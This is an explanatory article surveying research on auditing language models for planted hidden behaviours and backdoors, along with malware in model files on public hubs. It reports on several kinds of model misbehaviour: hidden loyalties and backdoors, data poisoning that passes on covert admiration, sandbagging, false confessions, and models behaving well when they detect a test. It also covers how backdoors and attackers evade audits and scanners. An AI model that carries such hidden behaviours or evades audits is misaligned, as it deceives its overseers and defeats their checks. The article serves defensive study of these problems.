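| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri's reports |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 with Petri's reports |
| Is sceptical about specific AI laws | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, 15 of 16 with helper-written passages |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only praise | Rarely | 15 of 16 when the suspect model writes the user's messages |

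The last result came from an indirect clue. When the model had to write a user's message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated such users.

The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from examples and received the stronger secrecy training. Tools that read the model's internals raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger secrecy training.

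Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the test has no false-alarm rate. The agent may also have failed on some models because their planted behaviour was too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an untrained 14-billion-parameter model, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. In their own checks, however, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the larger models showed the behaviour more strongly than the original did.

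### Asking a model what it is hiding

The simplest audit is to ask the model about its aims. Secrecy training makes this less effective, but distillation may help. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained copies of the original model on the answers that 14 AuditBench models gave to everyday requests. The copies apparently learned the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. When an instruction pressed them to disclose the behaviour, the AuditBench models did so in about 22% of answers and the copies in 65% at their peak. An AI auditor that saw three of these answers identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the AuditBench models.

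The gains mostly disappeared when the copy came from a different original model. Pressing a model for disclosure also produces false confessions. Prasanna and colleagues found that a model with no hidden aim often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) measured both hits and false alarms. In the attack it studied, a model told to admire a person or institution writes ordinary-looking training examples. Other models trained on these examples pick up the admiration, although the examples never mention that person or institution. None of the 11 defences applied to the training data reliably stopped this, so auditing the finished model is the main chance of catching it.

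The standard version made models always favour Ronald Reagan. The conditional version, a backdoor, made them favour Catholicism when a message mentioned Reagan. The auditors' questions included "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and another AI model judged whether something was wrong with the answers.

| Model | Standard attack flagged | Conditional backdoor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
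| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

If one model in 1,000 were poisoned in this way, a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 30% would mean that only about 0.3% of flags were correct. The judge also seldom identified what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of those of the other two models.

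Three of the backdoored models were flagged about as often as the clean model, as expected, since the questions did not contain the trigger. Gemma 3 was an exception, which Draganov and colleagues do not discuss when they conclude that backdoors evade audits. The judge flagged its backdoored version 80% of the time and its clean version 10%, and no other model had a clean version for comparison. The poisoning may also have changed Gemma 3's answers to questions without the trigger. But the judge never identified the problem as a backdoor. It also flagged the clean model 30% of the time in one set of tests and 10% in the other, so all of these rates are probably imprecise.

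Petri did worse than direct questions. With its standard instructions, it rated the need for attention at 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for models with the standard attack, and at 6.4 for the clean model.

Knowing what to look for should help an auditor, and Lamerton and Roger tested how much. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then audited the models with different amounts of information. When they did not use the politician's name, five questioning techniques revealed nothing in 3,150 responses, even when the questions drew on knowledge of what triggered the behaviour. When they used the name, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

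When Petri had full information, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of audits before this training. Questions specific enough to reveal a hidden loyalty may also draw similar answers from a model without one.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A backdoor must be somewhere in the model even when its trigger is absent, so an auditor could search the model's weights instead of its answers. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, compared many such methods in competitions. Reese and colleagues divide them into two main groups, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has clean models for comparison, but in large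 models a backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

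Later in 2026, Bulut tested a different approach in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* In the test scenario, a team has a trusted model and receives a retrained version from a supplier, with a short brief describing what the retraining should have changed. A program compares the two sets of weights and lists, on one page, the words that the retraining affects most. A language model then reads the page and the brief and looks for changes that the brief does not mention.

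The main backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address when a secret phrase appeared. The page can show that the model now favours "invalid" where an address should end in "test", but it cannot show the phrase. The language model flagged most of these backdoors and correctly described the change in all the ones it flagged. It did much worse on other kinds of backdoor.

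| Retrained model | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on to the original weights | 0 of 48 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |

For the main backdoor, these rates give a $d'$ of 3.1, far higher than for any group of human reviewers discussed so far. But if one retrained model in 1,000 contained this backdoor, only about 4% of the flags would be correct. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short program with a fixed rule for reading the page.

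A simple test that ran the models worked at least as well. It gave the original and retrained models six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the words that became more likely after retraining. With this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The test worked without the secret phrase because the backdoor slightly changed the model's word probabilities even when it did not change the answer. A tester who reads only the answers would miss this change, but someone with the weights can check the probabilities.

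Both methods need the original model. Having something to compare with seems to matter as much here as it did for people reviewing code. In an earlier test by Bulut, a language model with access to the weights picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when given them one at a time. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that leading AI models could often tell which language model was suspicious from the weights alone, but not what it did.

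Auditors can learn less when they have no original model to compare against. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors received one model at a time and could inspect its weights and run it. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of 103 clean models, but also cleared 47 of 114 that the researchers had edited to contain a backdoor. A "clean" verdict from this auditor would therefore cut the odds of such a backdoor by only a little more than half.

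### Malicious files on public hubs

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, even if the model itself has no backdoor. Most scanners compare the file with a list of dangerous functions, but attackers can use functions that are not on the list or pack the file in a way the scanner cannot read.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads each model in a controlled process and records what the model does to the computer. Ali and Case used it to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs between late March and early May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that let an attacker control the user's computer. That model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

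The table compares ModelShield with four scanners that inspect files without running them. The first results column covers the 41 malicious models found on Hugging Face, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages. The other two columns come from a separate test on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Detected among the 41 | Malicious models missed in the test | Harmless models flagged in the test |
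|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

Hugging Face's own checks include PickleScan, which missed 18 of the 41. But the comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield found. Any that it missed are not counted, even if another scanner would have caught them.

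In 23 of ModelShield's 37 misses in the separate test, the supposedly malicious code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. In most of the others, the code could not run properly, often because it needed Windows or software that was not installed. The misses are therefore less serious than they look, but code that waits for a particular computer or input could escape detection in the same way.

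Malicious models are so rare that even a scanner with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. About one in 2,600 of the scanned Hugging Face models was malicious, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless models would raise about 1,050 false alarms and detect at most 41 malicious models. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that also watched models as they loaded, where 84% of the flagged models were harmless.

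The one-in-2,600 figure is a rare measurement of prevalence, but it covers only malware in files. These scanners would be unlikely to detect behaviour planted in models.

### What people still have to do after an alarm

An alarm about a file is usually the easiest to check. For example, ModelShield's record might show that loading a model read the user's private login key and then sent data to an outside address. Harmless software can also read sensitive files or open connections, so ModelShield raises an alarm only for a harmful combination. Anyone who reads the record can see what happened, with little need to guess the intent of the model's maker.

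Alarms about weights need more work, because a reviewer has to decide whether the change was intended. When Bulut's brief described the redirect as deliberate, the language model flagged only one of the 47 main backdoors. That is the right result if the brief is accurate, but somebody has to write the brief and check that it is accurate. The reviewer also has to find out what triggers the behaviour, because the weights page does not show this.

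People have to read the transcripts of automated conversations. Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts of possible problems for a person to review. Lamerton and Roger read every response that their AI judge flagged before they counted it as a detection. In a check of 50 conversations, the judge's labels differed from human labels in five, all of them false alarms.

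Direct questioning gives people the least information to act on. A reviewer warned only that "something is off", with no suspected aim or trigger, does not know what to test next. Comparing the model with a clean version, if one exists, may be the best next step.

Developers can sometimes act without knowing whether a model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that they train models on a few correct answers to a test before relying on its results. In their experiments, this always restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but that improvement did no damage when the training was used as a precaution.

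### From planted behaviours to unknown ones

Researchers can score these tools only on planted behaviour, which may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model. But planted behaviour can be harder to find than accidental behaviour if its makers work to conceal it, as they did with Cedar.

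Most of the models in these tests also did not try to recognise an audit. A more capable model might behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test, as automated audits often do. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's coding audits passed for real use. The average score on their scale was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model reliably evades audits by reasoning about whether it is being tested, so nobody can yet measure how well auditors would do against such a model.

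Attackers could also adapt. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and Taylor and colleagues did not let the planting team train its models to evade tools that read model internals. A real attacker could download most of these tools and keep adjusting a model until it passed. For some backdoors, no efficient test exists under standard cryptographic assumptions.

These doubts apply mainly to clean results. If an audit identifies a trigger and anyone can use it to reproduce the harmful behaviour, the finding stands however the tool performed on other models. A clean result is only as reliable as the tool's record on similar behaviour in similar models, and a small change in the attack can completely alter that record. For example, the reader of weight pages that caught 85% of the main backdoors caught none when the attacker changed one character of the address.
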